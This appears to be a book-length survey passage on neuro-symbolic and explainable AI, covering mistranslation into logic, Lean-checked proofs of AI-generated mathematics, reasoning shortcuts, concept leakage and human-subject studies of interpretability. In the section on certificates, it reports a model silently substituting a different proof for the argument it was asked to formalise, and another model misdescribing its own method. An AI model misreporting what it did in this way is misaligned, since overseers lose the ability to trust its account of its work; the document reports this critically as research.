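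| In symbols | ∀x (MayEnter(x) → Member(x)) | ∀x (Member(x) → MayEnter(x)) |
| Assume Ana may not enter | No contradiction | Contradiction |
| Assume Ana may enter | No contradiction | No contradiction |
| Answer | Not settled | She may enter |

The sentences don't settle whether Ana may enter, because she could be a member whom the club has banned for a month. With the arrow reversed, the solver proves that she may enter: every member may enter, Ana is a member, so Ana may enter. The derivation is valid, short and easy to read. It also passes the test that MYCIN's explanations passed, because deleting the first premise removes the conclusion.

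A person who compares the formula with the original sentence can see what went wrong, which no one can do by inspecting a network's weights. But many users will see only the final English summary. If the model that misread "only" also writes that summary, it may restore the original wording ("Only members may enter, and Ana is a member, so she may enter"), and users won't see the formula that contained the mistake.

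Whether this is a mistake is also debatable. Most people who read "Only members may enter" on a club door would assume that members can normally go in. Logic can't determine which meaning the sign's writer intended, so the translator must choose. An advantage of the formula is that it records this choice.

A translation can also be too literal. A prover given only the statement that Ana is in Paris can't determine whether she is in France, because the premise that Paris is in France is missing. People leave out such premises because everyone knows them, and a language model that answers directly will usually fill them in.

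### How often translations go wrong

Error rates depend heavily on the model and the text. Yuhuai Wu and colleagues, in *Autoformalization with Large Language Models* (2022), found that OpenAI's Codex translated about a quarter of a sample of competition problems perfectly. People also make mistakes when they translate problems into formal statements. In a 2022 discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive*, Albert Jiang counted about 40 fixes to the formal statements in the first version of miniF2F, a widely used set of 488 competition problems. If each fix concerned a different problem, about 8 per cent of the problems needed correcting.

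*miniF2F-Lean Revisited* (2025) reports a much higher figure, with discrepancies between the formal and English statements in more than half the problems. It also tested a complete pipeline that translates the English into a formal statement and then tries to prove it. The best translator had a published accuracy of 97 per cent and the best prover 69 per cent. Multiplying the two gives an expected accuracy of about 67 per cent, but the pipeline achieved only about 36 per cent. Some provers had probably earned credit for proving formal statements that were easier than the English problems.

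Translation improved quickly in 2026, at least in mathematics. In May, researchers at Meta claimed to have formalised 26 textbooks, but according to Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* the result was full of errors. In September, Anthropic announced that a swarm of agents had formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days, and experts concluded that it had worked. A famous theorem is an easy case in one respect, because its statement is short and mathematicians agree on what it means. For everyday text, *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026) still describes translation as the bottleneck in many such systems.

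*Logic-LM* feeds the solver's error messages back to the language model, which then revises the formulas. Other systems restrict the model to output that the solver can run. Both methods guard against malformed formulas, but they can miss a well-formed formula that mistranslates the original text, such as "every member may enter."

*LINC* has the model produce several translations, runs the prover on each and takes the majority answer. Suppose each translation has a 20 per cent chance of being wrong, and all the wrong ones lead to the same wrong answer. With three independent translations, the majority is wrong with probability

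3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 0.104

so voting cuts the error rate roughly in half. The translations aren't independent, though, because they come from the same model. If it misreads "only" every time, the vote will be unanimous and wrong.

A model can also translate the formulas back into English for comparison with the original, but then someone has to check that translation too. For important statements, people still read the formulas themselves. Google DeepMind keeps a public collection of unsolved conjectures in formal language and asks contributors to report and correct "misformalisations" (Reservoir, *Formal Conjectures*).

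### Solvers compared with plain reasoning models

*LINC* improved performance in nearly every setting tested. With GPT-4, it scored 26 percentage points higher than chain of thought on ProofWriter, where a computer generates the sentences from simple patterns. On FOLIO, where people wrote the sentences, it did about as well as chain of thought. This would fit with the prover's advantage being largely lost when the text is hard to translate into logic. The two methods also tended to make different mistakes, so each might catch some of the other's.

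More recent language models need less help from solvers. *When Do Symbolic Solvers Enhance Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (2025) reports that solvers still help on problems that require repeated backtracking. An example would be a seating plan in which each guest refuses to sit next to certain others. A solver can try an arrangement, find that it fails at the last chair, undo only as much as necessary and continue. Chain of thought remained better on problems that need only a few steps, or that depend on facts the text leaves out. Some researchers have dropped the solver altogether. In *Non-Interactive Symbolic-Aided Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning* (2025), the model writes its reasoning in a symbolic style but carries out the steps itself, so the steps are no longer guaranteed to be valid.

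DeepMind's hybrids AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry solved four of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025). A year later, OpenAI said that an experimental language model had solved five of the six 2025 problems. The model worked entirely in ordinary text, and The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold hints that AI may soon tackle even longer* emphasises that it used no symbolic tools. The problems differed between the two years, and OpenAI arranged the grading itself, but the result made it hard to argue that language models need a solver to reason at this level.

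Hybrids now often use logic only to check an answer that a network has already reached. OpenAI announced ten results in August 2026. According to the announcement, quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, people used a model to turn its arguments into manuscripts, and the model formalised them afterwards.

### AlphaGeometry and AlphaProof

AlphaGeometry, which DeepMind published in January 2024, alternates between a language model and a symbolic engine. The engine uses rules of geometry to derive everything it can from the facts given about a diagram. If the desired conclusion isn't among the results, the language model proposes an addition to the diagram, such as a new point, and the engine tries again.

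For example, suppose a triangle ABC has AB = AC, and the task is to prove that the angles at B and C are equal. The engine gets nowhere with the triangle alone. The language model proposes a point D at the midpoint of BC. The engine can then reason as follows:

1. AB = AC, because the problem says so.
2. BD = CD, because D is the midpoint.
3. AD is a side of both smaller triangles, ABD and ACD.
4. The two triangles have three matching sides, so they are congruent, and their angles at B and C are equal.

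AlphaProof handles other branches of mathematics and uses Lean, a programming language for writing theorems and proofs. A small, fixed part of Lean checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. AlphaProof's network proposes a step, Lean carries it out and returns what remains to be proved, and a search modelled on AlphaZero's explores the most promising continuations. At the 2024 Olympiad, people translated the problems into Lean by hand, so AlphaProof did not risk mistranslating them.

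The work is divided much as in AlphaGo, but AlphaGo's lines of play end in the value network's scores, while a completed proof rests on facts that are given in the problem or that mathematicians accept. The network's scores helped the program find the proof, but they don't appear in it, and its validity doesn't depend on them.

### Why it is true and why the program tried it

The four steps of AlphaGeometry's proof fully explain why the angles are equal, but not why the program added the midpoint of BC. The program could also have defined D as the point where the line that halves the angle at A meets BC, and a very similar proof would have worked. A geometry teacher might say that she was looking for the triangle's line of symmetry. The language model may have represented the symmetry too, or it may have seen many training examples in which the midpoint of a side was useful. To find out,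 an investigator would need to look inside the language model, because the program's log contains only the probability that the model gave to this construction, which is no more informative than the policy network's probability for move 37.

The proof also leaves out failed attempts. If the program tried 50 other points before D, the proof wouldn't show them.

Lean checks whether a proof is correct regardless of where it came from, so it would accept a correct proof that someone had typed at random. Mathematicians can therefore rely on a Lean proof without trusting the network that wrote it, but the proof is no evidence of how the network found it. The proof certifies the result, which would satisfy someone who, like Ferrucci, wants a rationale to check.

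In *Logic-LM*, by contrast, the solver itself derives the answer from the formulas, so its derivation both justifies the answer and shows how the solver reached it. The language model's choice of formulas remains unexplained.

### When the certificate and the written proof differ

Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a true statement with a false proof. The statement is that

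x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The proof factorised the left side as (x − 1)(x + 1)² and claimed that both factors are non-negative. The factorisation is wrong, since at x = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factorised one equals −1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). Asked to write "this argument" in Lean, the model returned a proof with the correct factors, and Lean accepted it. Lean's check was sound, but it verified a different argument from the one the model was given. Given a correct proof of a statement about matrices, the model again returned a different proof.

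Bastounis and colleagues attribute this to the way such systems revise their Lean code until Lean accepts it as a proof of the stated theorem. The process doesn't check the code against the written argument, and if that argument is wrong, the model can succeed only by departing from it. The result resembles Haiku's explanation of its addition, in which it gave the correct answer but described a method it hadn't used.

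They then examined a much more important case. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, can blow up in finite time. The company published a long paper with Lean code. In one step, the paper bounds a quantity's first *m* derivatives using *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the closest Lean theorem uses *m* + 5. For a bound involving pressure, the Lean code proves a different inequality by a substantially different method.

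Bastounis and colleagues don't claim the paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. If so, mathematicians have good reason to believe the theorem, but somewhat less reason to believe each step in the paper, which is the version they would read to understand the theorem.

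The paper also argues that resolving every ambiguity in mathematical prose is harder than the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop, which no algorithm can solve in general. This rules out a perfect automatic translator, but people can still carefully check a particular proof.

### The 722 manuscripts

In February 2026, after trying an internal model on ten research problems, OpenAI noted in *Our First Proof submissions* that proofs like the model's are hard to verify without expert review. On 6 October it published 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results, which is far more than experts could review quickly. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports the company's warning that some results without Lean proofs could contain problems.

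*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that about 42 per cent of the manuscripts had Lean proofs. Quanta Magazine gives about a third, perhaps because it counted differently. The warning proved justified within a day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. All three came from a cluster without Lean proofs, as thezvi points out in *New Math from OpenAI*. Lean would not have accepted the faulty argument as written.

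OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, thought the company should have announced the verified manuscripts first. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most results to be correct or fixable, but also expected some errors, possibly serious ones. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) adds that he worried about the unformalised proofs.

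When a proof is written in Lean, the computer checks the argument, and people need to check that the theorem is stated correctly. One of the manuscripts claims that the Riemann zeta function, which governs how prime numbers are distributed, has no zeros in a region that mathematicians had never been able to rule out. The paper is 199 pages long, but Leech and colleagues note that the theorem takes only nine lines to state in Lean and uses the standard library's definition of the zeta function, so there is little room for a mistranslation. A specialist can check those nine lines instead of the whole argument. On 10 October, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements in the release as a whole matched the original problems. Until someone does, a Lean proof in the collection could be a valid proof of something slightly different, like the proof about Ana.

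Knowing that a theorem is true also doesn't mean understanding why. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to some 13 million lines of code, which a computer can check but no person will ever read in full. The written manuscripts are shorter but not always clearer. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician describes a senior colleague who tried to read the solution to one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. For such a reader, the proof explains only in principle why the theorem is true, much as a printout of a network's weights explains its output.

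The release contains much less about how the model found its results. OpenAI supplied the prompts and a condensed summary of the model's attempts for only ten results. Even these summaries may be incomplete, since a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced the model. The model tried about 4,000 problems, and Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the ones the model failed to solve.

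## When a hybrid's symbols do not mean what they say

DeepProbLog learned to recognise handwritten digits from their sums alone, because a network that misread digits would get some of the sums wrong. With some other rules, a network can misread every input and still get every answer right. The hybrid then reasons correctly from symbols whose names don't match what they represent, which researchers call a reasoning shortcut. Hybrids can also have concept leakage, in which a symbol is roughly accurate but its numerical value carries extra information about the answer. In both cases, an explanation can record every step correctly and still mislead the reader.

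### Swapping yes and no

Suppose a system receives two images, each of a 0 or a 1, and must determine whether the digits differ. Logicians call this rule XOR (exclusive or). One network reads each image in turn and learns only from pairs of images and the correct answer for each pair.

| Images | Correct reading | Swapped reading | Answer from either reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | same |
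| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | different |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | different |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | same |

A network that reads every 0 as a 1 and every 1 as a 0 misreads every digit but still gives the right answer for every pair. More data wouldn't help, because the table already covers all possible pairs. If someone shows the system a 0 and then a 1 and asks why it answered "different", the trace lists the first digit as a 1 and the second as a 0. The trace is faithful, since changing either reading changes the answer.

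*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025), an overview of research on reasoning shortcuts, contrasts XOR with addition. Two 0s add up to 0 and two 1s add up to 2, so a network that read 0s as 1s and 1s as 0s would get both sums wrong. XOR gives the same result for both pairs, so the network would still answer correctly. The swap would also cause errors if the system had to say whether three digits include an odd number of 1s, because three 0s include none and three 1s include three. A small change to the rule can therefore determine whether correct answers are evidence that the network's symbols mean what they should.

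### Pedestrians and red lights

A self-driving car might have a rule to stop for a pedestrian or a red light. Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, point out that a network can satisfy this rule perfectly while classifying pedestrians as red lights, because the car should stop for either. Such a car would stop for a child in the road but give "red light" as its reason.

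This is harmless as long as the car only needs to stop. But suppose a company puts the same network in an ambulance and adds a rule that it may pass red lights in an emergency. The network labels the child as a red light, so the logic makes the ambulance drive on.

The confusion would also undermine a formal safety proof. Engineers could prove that the car always stops when the symbol "pedestrian" is true, but the proof wouldn't cover pedestrians whom the network labels as red lights. As with the mistranslated sentence about Ana, the proof would be valid, but readers would misunderstand what it proved.

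### Counting the shortcuts

Marconato and colleagues traced shortcuts to four features of a learning problem. The rule may give the same answer for several combinations of concepts, and the training data may omit the combinations that would expose a mistake. Training may reward only correct answers, and the network's design may allow it to learn any mapping from images to symbols.

To count the shortcuts, let g be a true combination of concepts, α(g) the combination that the network reports for it, and β the rule that turns a combination into an answer. The network gets every training answer right if

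β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

Only one of the mappings α that satisfy this is correct, and the rest are shortcuts. If the data include every combination and the network can learn any mapping, then n combinations that lead to the same answer allow nⁿ mappings, because the network can output any of the n for each of them. Multiplying these numbers for all the answers gives the total number of mappings, including the correct one.

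Under XOR, two combinations give "same" and two give "different", so there are 2² × 2² = 16 mappings, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the network has to read each image separately and in the same way, only the correct mapping and the swap remain. The task with three digits has 4⁴ × 4⁴ = 65,536 mappings. In a collection of real driving scenes described by 21 concepts, the researchers counted 280 combinations that lead to "stop", so this answer alone allows 280²⁸⁰ mappings, a number with 686 digits.

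A large count means that correct answers can't rule out a shortcut, not that training will end in one. To see how often it does, the researchers trained DeepProbLog and two other kinds of hybrid until they had 30 nearly perfect models of each. In the task with three digits, every model had learned a shortcut, even though the networks received the digits themselves instead of images. When the task was to add two handwritten digits, 83 to 100 per cent of the models had learned one, depending on the kind of hybrid. But when the researchers made the networks process each digit separately, none had. DeepProbLog's success at learning digits from sums thus depended on processing each digit separately as well as on the rule.

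### Correct answers from wrong concepts

Processing digits separately isn't enough if the training data are too limited. In another test, Marconato and colleagues trained hybrids on only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits. The digits in each pair were either both even, such as 4 and 6, or both odd, such as 3 and 9. A network can get all of these sums right by swapping 0 with 5, 1 with 6, 2 with 7, 3 with 8 and 4 with 9. It then reads 4 + 6 as 9 + 1, and 3 + 9 as 8 + 4.

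The table shows the hybrids' F1 scores on new images. The score runs from 0 to 100 and is high only if a model finds most examples of each class and seldom reports the class by mistake. Semantic loss penalises a network during training for breaking the rules. Logic tensor networks use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true.

| Task | Hybrid | Answers | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding digits, 16 pairs | DeepProbLog | 85.1 | 0.1 |
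| Adding digits, 16 pairs | Semantic loss | 99.3 | 0.2 |
| Adding digits, 16 pairs | Logic tensor network | 98.1 | 0.3 |
| Real driving scenes | DeepProbLog | 71.4 | 39.4 |

Judged by its answers alone, the semantic loss hybrid seemed to read the digits almost perfectly, but it got nearly all of them wrong. The driving result is less damning than it looks. Even with labels for every concept, DeepProbLog's concept score reached only about 60, partly because some labels were poor, so the shortcut lowered its score by about 20 points, not 60.

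These experiments are small, and the digit pairs were chosen to produce shortcuts. Marconato and colleagues write in their overview that shortcuts occur in many standard benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell how common they are in real applications.

### Labels, extra tasks and uncertainty

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts in the training data, but this can take a lot of work. The driving data contain about 16,000 training scenes, so labelling 21 concepts in each takes about 336,000 judgements. In Marconato and colleagues' 2023 experiments, these labels raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its answer score from 71.4 to 68.2.

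Labelling only a few well-chosen digits should take much less work, but a remedy that rules out every shortcut in theory can still fail in training. In the test with 16 pairs, labels for the 4s and the 9s should be enough. Once the network reads 4 correctly, the sum 4 + 6 = 10 determines the 6, 4 + 8 = 12 determines the 8, and the other digits follow in the same way. Yet with these labels alone, DeepProbLog's concept score stayed at 0.1. It rose to 88.0 only when the researchers added a penalty that pushed the network to use all ten digits about equally often.

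The researchers also tried making the hybrids redraw each image from their symbols. This discourages a network from using one symbol for two different digits, but it doesn't stop the network from giving each digit its own wrong symbol. The concept scores stayed at 0.1 or below.

Training on a second task worked much better. Suppose the only sums in the data are 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and 1 + 3 = 4. A network can get them all right by reading 0 as 1, 1 as 0, 2 as 1 and 3 as 4, because 1 + 0 = 1, 1 + 1 = 2 and 0 + 4 = 4. If it also has to multiply the digits, this reading turns 0 × 2 into 1 × 1 and gives 1 instead of 0. DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0 after training on addition, 37.6 after multiplication and 99.8 after both. How much effort this takes depends on whether a suitable task exists. Recordings of ambulances passing red lights would help a network distinguish lights from pedestrians,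 but someone would have to collect them.

Another approach is to leave the shortcut in place and have the system admit that it is unsure. In the XOR task, an honest system would give the correct reading and the swapped reading a probability of 0.5 each. DeepProbLog can't do this in its usual form, because it predicts each concept independently. If each image independently has a 0.5 chance of being a 1, the probability that they differ is

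0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5

and the answer becomes a coin toss. To answer reliably, the network must commit to one reading, although the data support both equally well. One solution is to average several networks, some of which have learned each reading. They agree on the answer and disagree about the digits, and the disagreement warns people not to trust the explanation. The overview by Marconato and colleagues includes such ensembles among its methods. They need no extra labels, but they take more computing, and a person still has to find out which reading is right.

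### Work on shortcuts since 2025

*Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) reports that remedies that don't use labels, such as redrawing the input, work only in limited settings and fail on harder benchmarks. It proposes building hybrids around prototypes, typical examples of each concept, instead. This greatly reduces the number of possible shortcuts if images of the same concept cluster together in the network's internal activity.

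Other researchers have tried to identify risky tasks before training. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) traces shortcuts to symmetries in the rules, like the one between pedestrians and red lights. A simple check is whether swapping two concept values turns one valid mapping into another. If it does, the task allows shortcuts, but a task with no such swap may still allow more complicated ones.

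Takemura and Inoue (2026), in *Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems*, put all the rules and constraints into a single matrix and conclude that how the logic connects to the network is critical. A better connection can presumably make training more likely to find the right symbols. But in the XOR task with two images, no connection can distinguish the correct reading from the swapped one without further information.

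Large vision models might supply that information. A model trained on millions of captioned photographs already associates pictures of pedestrians with the word "pedestrian" before anyone gives it a traffic rule, so its concepts come with labels. Theorists have derived limits on the risk of shortcuts for networks with prior training, and there is good reason to expect such training to help with common objects. It would probably help less with a specialised concept such as "early tumour", and further training on answers alone could shift even familiar concepts away from their meanings. The August 2026 version of the overview by Marconato and colleagues still discusses such models under extensions and open problems, where it also places the search for an effective remedy that doesn't need many labels.

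### Extra information in a concept's value

Concept bottleneck models learn from labelled concepts, which rules out most swaps. But they are prone to leakage because they usually pass on a number such as 0.9 for each concept, rather than a yes or no.

Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) tested this with an extreme case in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*. Their model predicted whether a handwritten digit was odd or even from just two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They left all the 4s and 5s out of the data, so both concepts were always false, and a model that used only this fact could do no better than 50 per cent. The model scored 69 per cent, so its concept predictions were leaking other information about the digit. Training hadn't encouraged the leak, because the researchers finished training the part that predicts the concepts before training the part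 that predicts the answer.

The leak occurs because the value for "is a 4" depends on how much an image resembles a 4. In an invented example, a 9 with a narrow loop might get 0.08 and a round 0 might get 0.001. The second part of the model can learn that values around 0.08 usually go with odd digits. The explanation "this digit is odd because there is an 8 per cent chance that it is a 4" would describe the calculation accurately but make no sense.

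Leakage gets worse when the list of concepts is incomplete. In another experiment, Mahinpei and colleagues generated three independent numbers and had a model predict whether at least two were positive. The model's only concepts were "the first is positive" and "the second is positive". The researchers measured its AUC, the probability that a random yes case gets a higher score than a random no case, with ties counting as half.

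It is possible to work out the best AUC for a model that knows only the two true concepts. In half of the yes cases, both numbers are positive, and these cases rank above every no case. In the other half, one number is positive and one negative. That is also true of half of the no cases, so a quarter of all comparisons are ties:

best AUC = 1 − ¼ × ½ = 0.875

The model reached 0.999, so its values for the first two numbers must have included almost all the information it needed about the third. Adding a spare unit for the missing concept didn't solve the problem, because the unit didn't consistently learn that concept.

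Margeloiu found something similar in the knee X-rays. When both parts were trained together with only one concept instead of ten, the typical error in the grade was 0.44 to 0.50, depending on the concept. Predicting the grade from the true value of that concept gave errors of 0.59 to 0.80. The model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so removing nine made surprisingly little difference. A radiologist might be told that a one-concept model had graded a knee by its bone spurs, but the number labelled "bone spur" would include much of what the network had found in the rest of the image.

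### Measuring and reducing leakage

*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as any accuracy above the best a model could achieve from the true concepts. For the odd and even digits, that is 69 − 50 = 19 percentage points. The measure is easy to understand, but it misses leakage in a model that is inaccurate for other reasons. The paper also notes that correcting a leaky model's concepts can make its answers worse, because the correction removes the extra information in their values. This may be why Koh and colleagues got slightly worse knee grades from correct concepts when training had given the concepts little weight.

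A more direct measure uses mutual information, written I, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) says that a concept leaks information about the task if

I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y)

where Ĉ is the predicted concept, C is the true concept and Y is the answer.

*Measuring What Matters* (2026) calculated the average excess for four designs, with one training run each. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.052. A design that represents each concept as a probability distribution scored highest, at 0.108, so although expressing uncertainty about concepts can reveal a shortcut, it doesn't prevent leakage. Another design scored only 0.002 because it predicted the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. Those concepts hardly affected the answer, so they are useless for explaining it.

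One remedy is to round every concept to yes or no before the second part of the model receives it. For the odd and even digits, this should remove nearly all the leakage, since almost every value would become no. But rounding also discards the difference between 0.51 and 0.99, which a doctor might want to know. It can also greatly reduce accuracy when the list of concepts is incomplete, as in the task with three numbers, where a model without leakage can't exceed 0.875. Mahinpei and colleagues suggest using such a drop as a sign that the list needs work.

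Rounding doesn't fully solve the problem either. The same researchers found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts can capture more about the images than one might expect. Eight such concepts have 2⁸ = 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of the 200 bird species its own code, and the bird task has 112 concepts.

Training the two parts separately, with the second learning from true concept values, prevents the second from learning to use the extra information. Margeloiu thought this might be the only version that works as intended. In the knee task, his one-concept models trained this way did about as well as the true concepts, and no longer far better. This training lowers accuracy somewhat, most visibly in the bird task.

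*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) claims to avoid this trade-off. Its method penalises concepts for carrying information about the image that isn't needed for the answer, and the paper reports much less leakage and higher accuracy with six kinds of concept model on three image datasets. By contrast, *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* notes that making a model rely only on its concepts can substantially reduce its performance. Both can be right, since much depends on which concepts are named. If the named concepts don't contain enough information to determine the answer, a model that is always right must get the rest from elsewhere.

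### Checking what the symbols mean

Even when a hybrid's rule is readable, the network that supplies its symbols still needs testing. Sometimes the test is easy. A passenger who sees "red light" on the screen when there is only a child in the road has discovered the shortcut from a single example.

Checking symbols also takes far fewer labels than training them. If a network misreads half of all pedestrians, the chance that it reads all 20 in a random sample correctly is 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. A network that misreads 5 per cent would still pass that check about a third of the time (0.95²⁰ = 0.36), so a small sample can reveal that symbols have been swapped but may miss occasional errors.

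This doesn't work when people can't judge the symbol for themselves, as with an early tumour, or when the problem is leakage. A radiologist may agree that the X-ray shows a bone spur but cannot see that the value 0.9 also reflects the state of the rest of the joint. Detecting leakage requires comparing the model's accuracy with the accuracy that the true concepts alone would allow, as Margeloiu did.

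## Whether people understand hybrids better

A concept model may not improve a doctor's decisions even if every symbol in it represents the concept it is named for. The doctor may be too busy to read the concepts, or may read them and miss one that is wrong. Only experiments with people can show whether readable steps help, and there are still few of them.

### Four measures of understanding

Researchers can test whether people understand a model by asking them to predict its output for a new case. They can also include cases that the model gets wrong and see whether people notice. Researchers also record when people rely on the model, since the ideal user follows it when it is right and overrules it when it is wrong. Finally, they can ask people how good the explanations were.

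We can learn little just from how often a person agrees with a model. Suppose a model correctly judges whether seven out of ten moles are cancerous, and a doctor agrees with seven of its ten judgments. She is right about all ten moles if she overruled the model's three mistakes, but about only four if she accepted those mistakes and overruled three correct judgments.

Satisfaction ratings are the weakest measure of understanding, because people can like an explanation that doesn't help them. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) had 104 people play Blackjack with advice from a model, then fill in a questionnaire about its explanations. Among people who used the more accurate model, those who saw its concepts gave an average score of 0.78 out of 1, while those who saw only its advice, with no explanation,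 gave 0.74. Ratings may still predict whether people will agree to use a system, which is different from whether they understand it.

### A transparent model and its mistakes

The best-known experiments on this subject tested a simple formula, not a hybrid or even a neural network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked 3,800 people to estimate the prices of flats in New York with the formula's help. One version used two features, adding $350,000 per bathroom and $1,000 per square foot to a fixed figure. The other used eight. Some people saw the formula with its numbers, while others saw only the price it gave. The researchers chose flats for which both versions gave the same rounded price, so for nearly all the flats, only the presentation differed between the groups.

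In the first experiment, people practised on ten flats and then priced twelve more. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's price, saw the actual output, and gave their own estimate. People who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at guessing the model's price. But they followed its advice no more closely than people who saw only the prices from the eight-feature version, although they reported slightly more confidence in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On ordinary flats, people would have been more accurate on average if they had accepted the model's price.

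The last flats tested whether people would notice when the formula went wrong. One was an invented flat with three bathrooms and only one bedroom. The formula doesn't account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so it priced the flat $700,000 higher than the same flat with one bathroom. People who could see the formula stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't, though seeing it might have been expected to help them spot the problem. The invented flat had no true price, but the experiment also included a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, and people who had no model estimated its price best.

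The researchers ran three more experiments to find out why.

| Experiment | People | What changed | Did people who saw the formula correct the three-bathroom price less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth, closer to the US average | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before they saw the model | No |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people got a warning about unusual flats | Yes without the warning, no with it |

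The likely explanation is that people who were busy with the formula paid less attention to the flat. In the third experiment, they had already looked at each flat and named a price. In the fourth, some people saw a warning in red text that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual. In the first two experiments, people might instead have been reluctant to move far from the model's high price because they had just guessed it. But the fourth experiment didn't include that guess, and the effect still appeared among people who saw no warning.

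The third experiment also measured reliance more directly, by how far people moved towards the model's price after they saw it:

weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's price − first estimate|

Someone who first says $800,000, sees a model's price of $1,200,000 and settles on $1,100,000 has moved $300,000 of the $400,000 toward the model's price, a weight of 0.75. People gave the two-feature formula no more weight than the eight-feature version without its formula. It also made no difference whether the researchers attributed the eight-feature version's prices to a model or to a human expert.

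The participants were lay people recruited online, and they worked on a single task with a few odd flats. A radiologist who reads a concept model's output every day might learn where to look. The formula also helped the researchers a great deal. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and her colleagues designed the trap flats by reading it and noticing how much each bathroom added to the predicted price, which they say would have been harder with a model they couldn't read. A readable model may therefore be much more useful to someone who has an afternoon to look for its faults than to someone with half a minute per case.

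### How much people can read

Doctors using MYCIN could ask for one rule at a time, but a hybrid may have many rules, and some may use terms the reader has just learned. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) measured how much harder this makes an explanation to follow. They wrote rules for recommending food or medicine to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. A rule might be that an alien who is grumpy when it rains should get dairy or vegetables. In some versions, they first defined a new term, such as "stormy" for an alien who is grumpy when it rains, then used it in the rules.

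Each new concept added about six seconds to the time people took, and the total reached about 20 seconds. Making the rules longer or more numerous added about ten seconds, and repeating a condition in several rules made little difference. People were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept each time than when they used a defined name. This is awkward for hybrids, because their main attraction is that they reason with named concepts. But the aliens' concepts were new to everyone, and names may slow people down less when they already know them, as a radiologist knows "bone spur".

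None of these changes clearly affected accuracy, perhaps because the researchers had told people to put accuracy before speed. But people were slower and made more mistakes when asked whether a recommendation would still be right after one fact about the alien changed, which is close to what a rejected loan applicant wants to know. People found explanations easier to use when they could work through them quickly, but the researchers point out that workers on this website earn more per hour if they finish sooner. The researchers recruited 900 people and analysed the answers of only 367, mainly because the others failed the practice questions, so the results describe people who could already follow such rules fairly well.

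Concepts in pictures are also difficult to use because people have to find them. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, showed 125 people photographs of places and a list of concepts that might be in them, such as a bed or a sofa. People ticked the concepts they saw, and the computer used a weighted sum of them to score four kinds of scene. A separate group saw ten example pictures of each scene instead of concepts. The last column shows how often the highest-scoring scene, or the scene people picked from the examples, matched the network's answer.

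| Explanation | Concepts recognised (%) | Median time per picture (seconds) | Network's answer predicted (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7 | 17.4 | 64.8 |
| 16 concepts | 61.0 | 27.5 | 63.2 |
| 32 concepts | 56.8 | 46.2 | 63.6 |
| Example pictures | – | 11.6 | 60.0 |

The researchers had picked photographs for which the weighted sum gives the network's answer if every tick is correct. A person who recognised everything would have scored 100 per cent, so people lost marks only by missing things or seeing things that weren't there. Guessing would have given 25 per cent, so both kinds of explanation helped, but people scored only slightly higher with the concepts than with the examples, and took longer.

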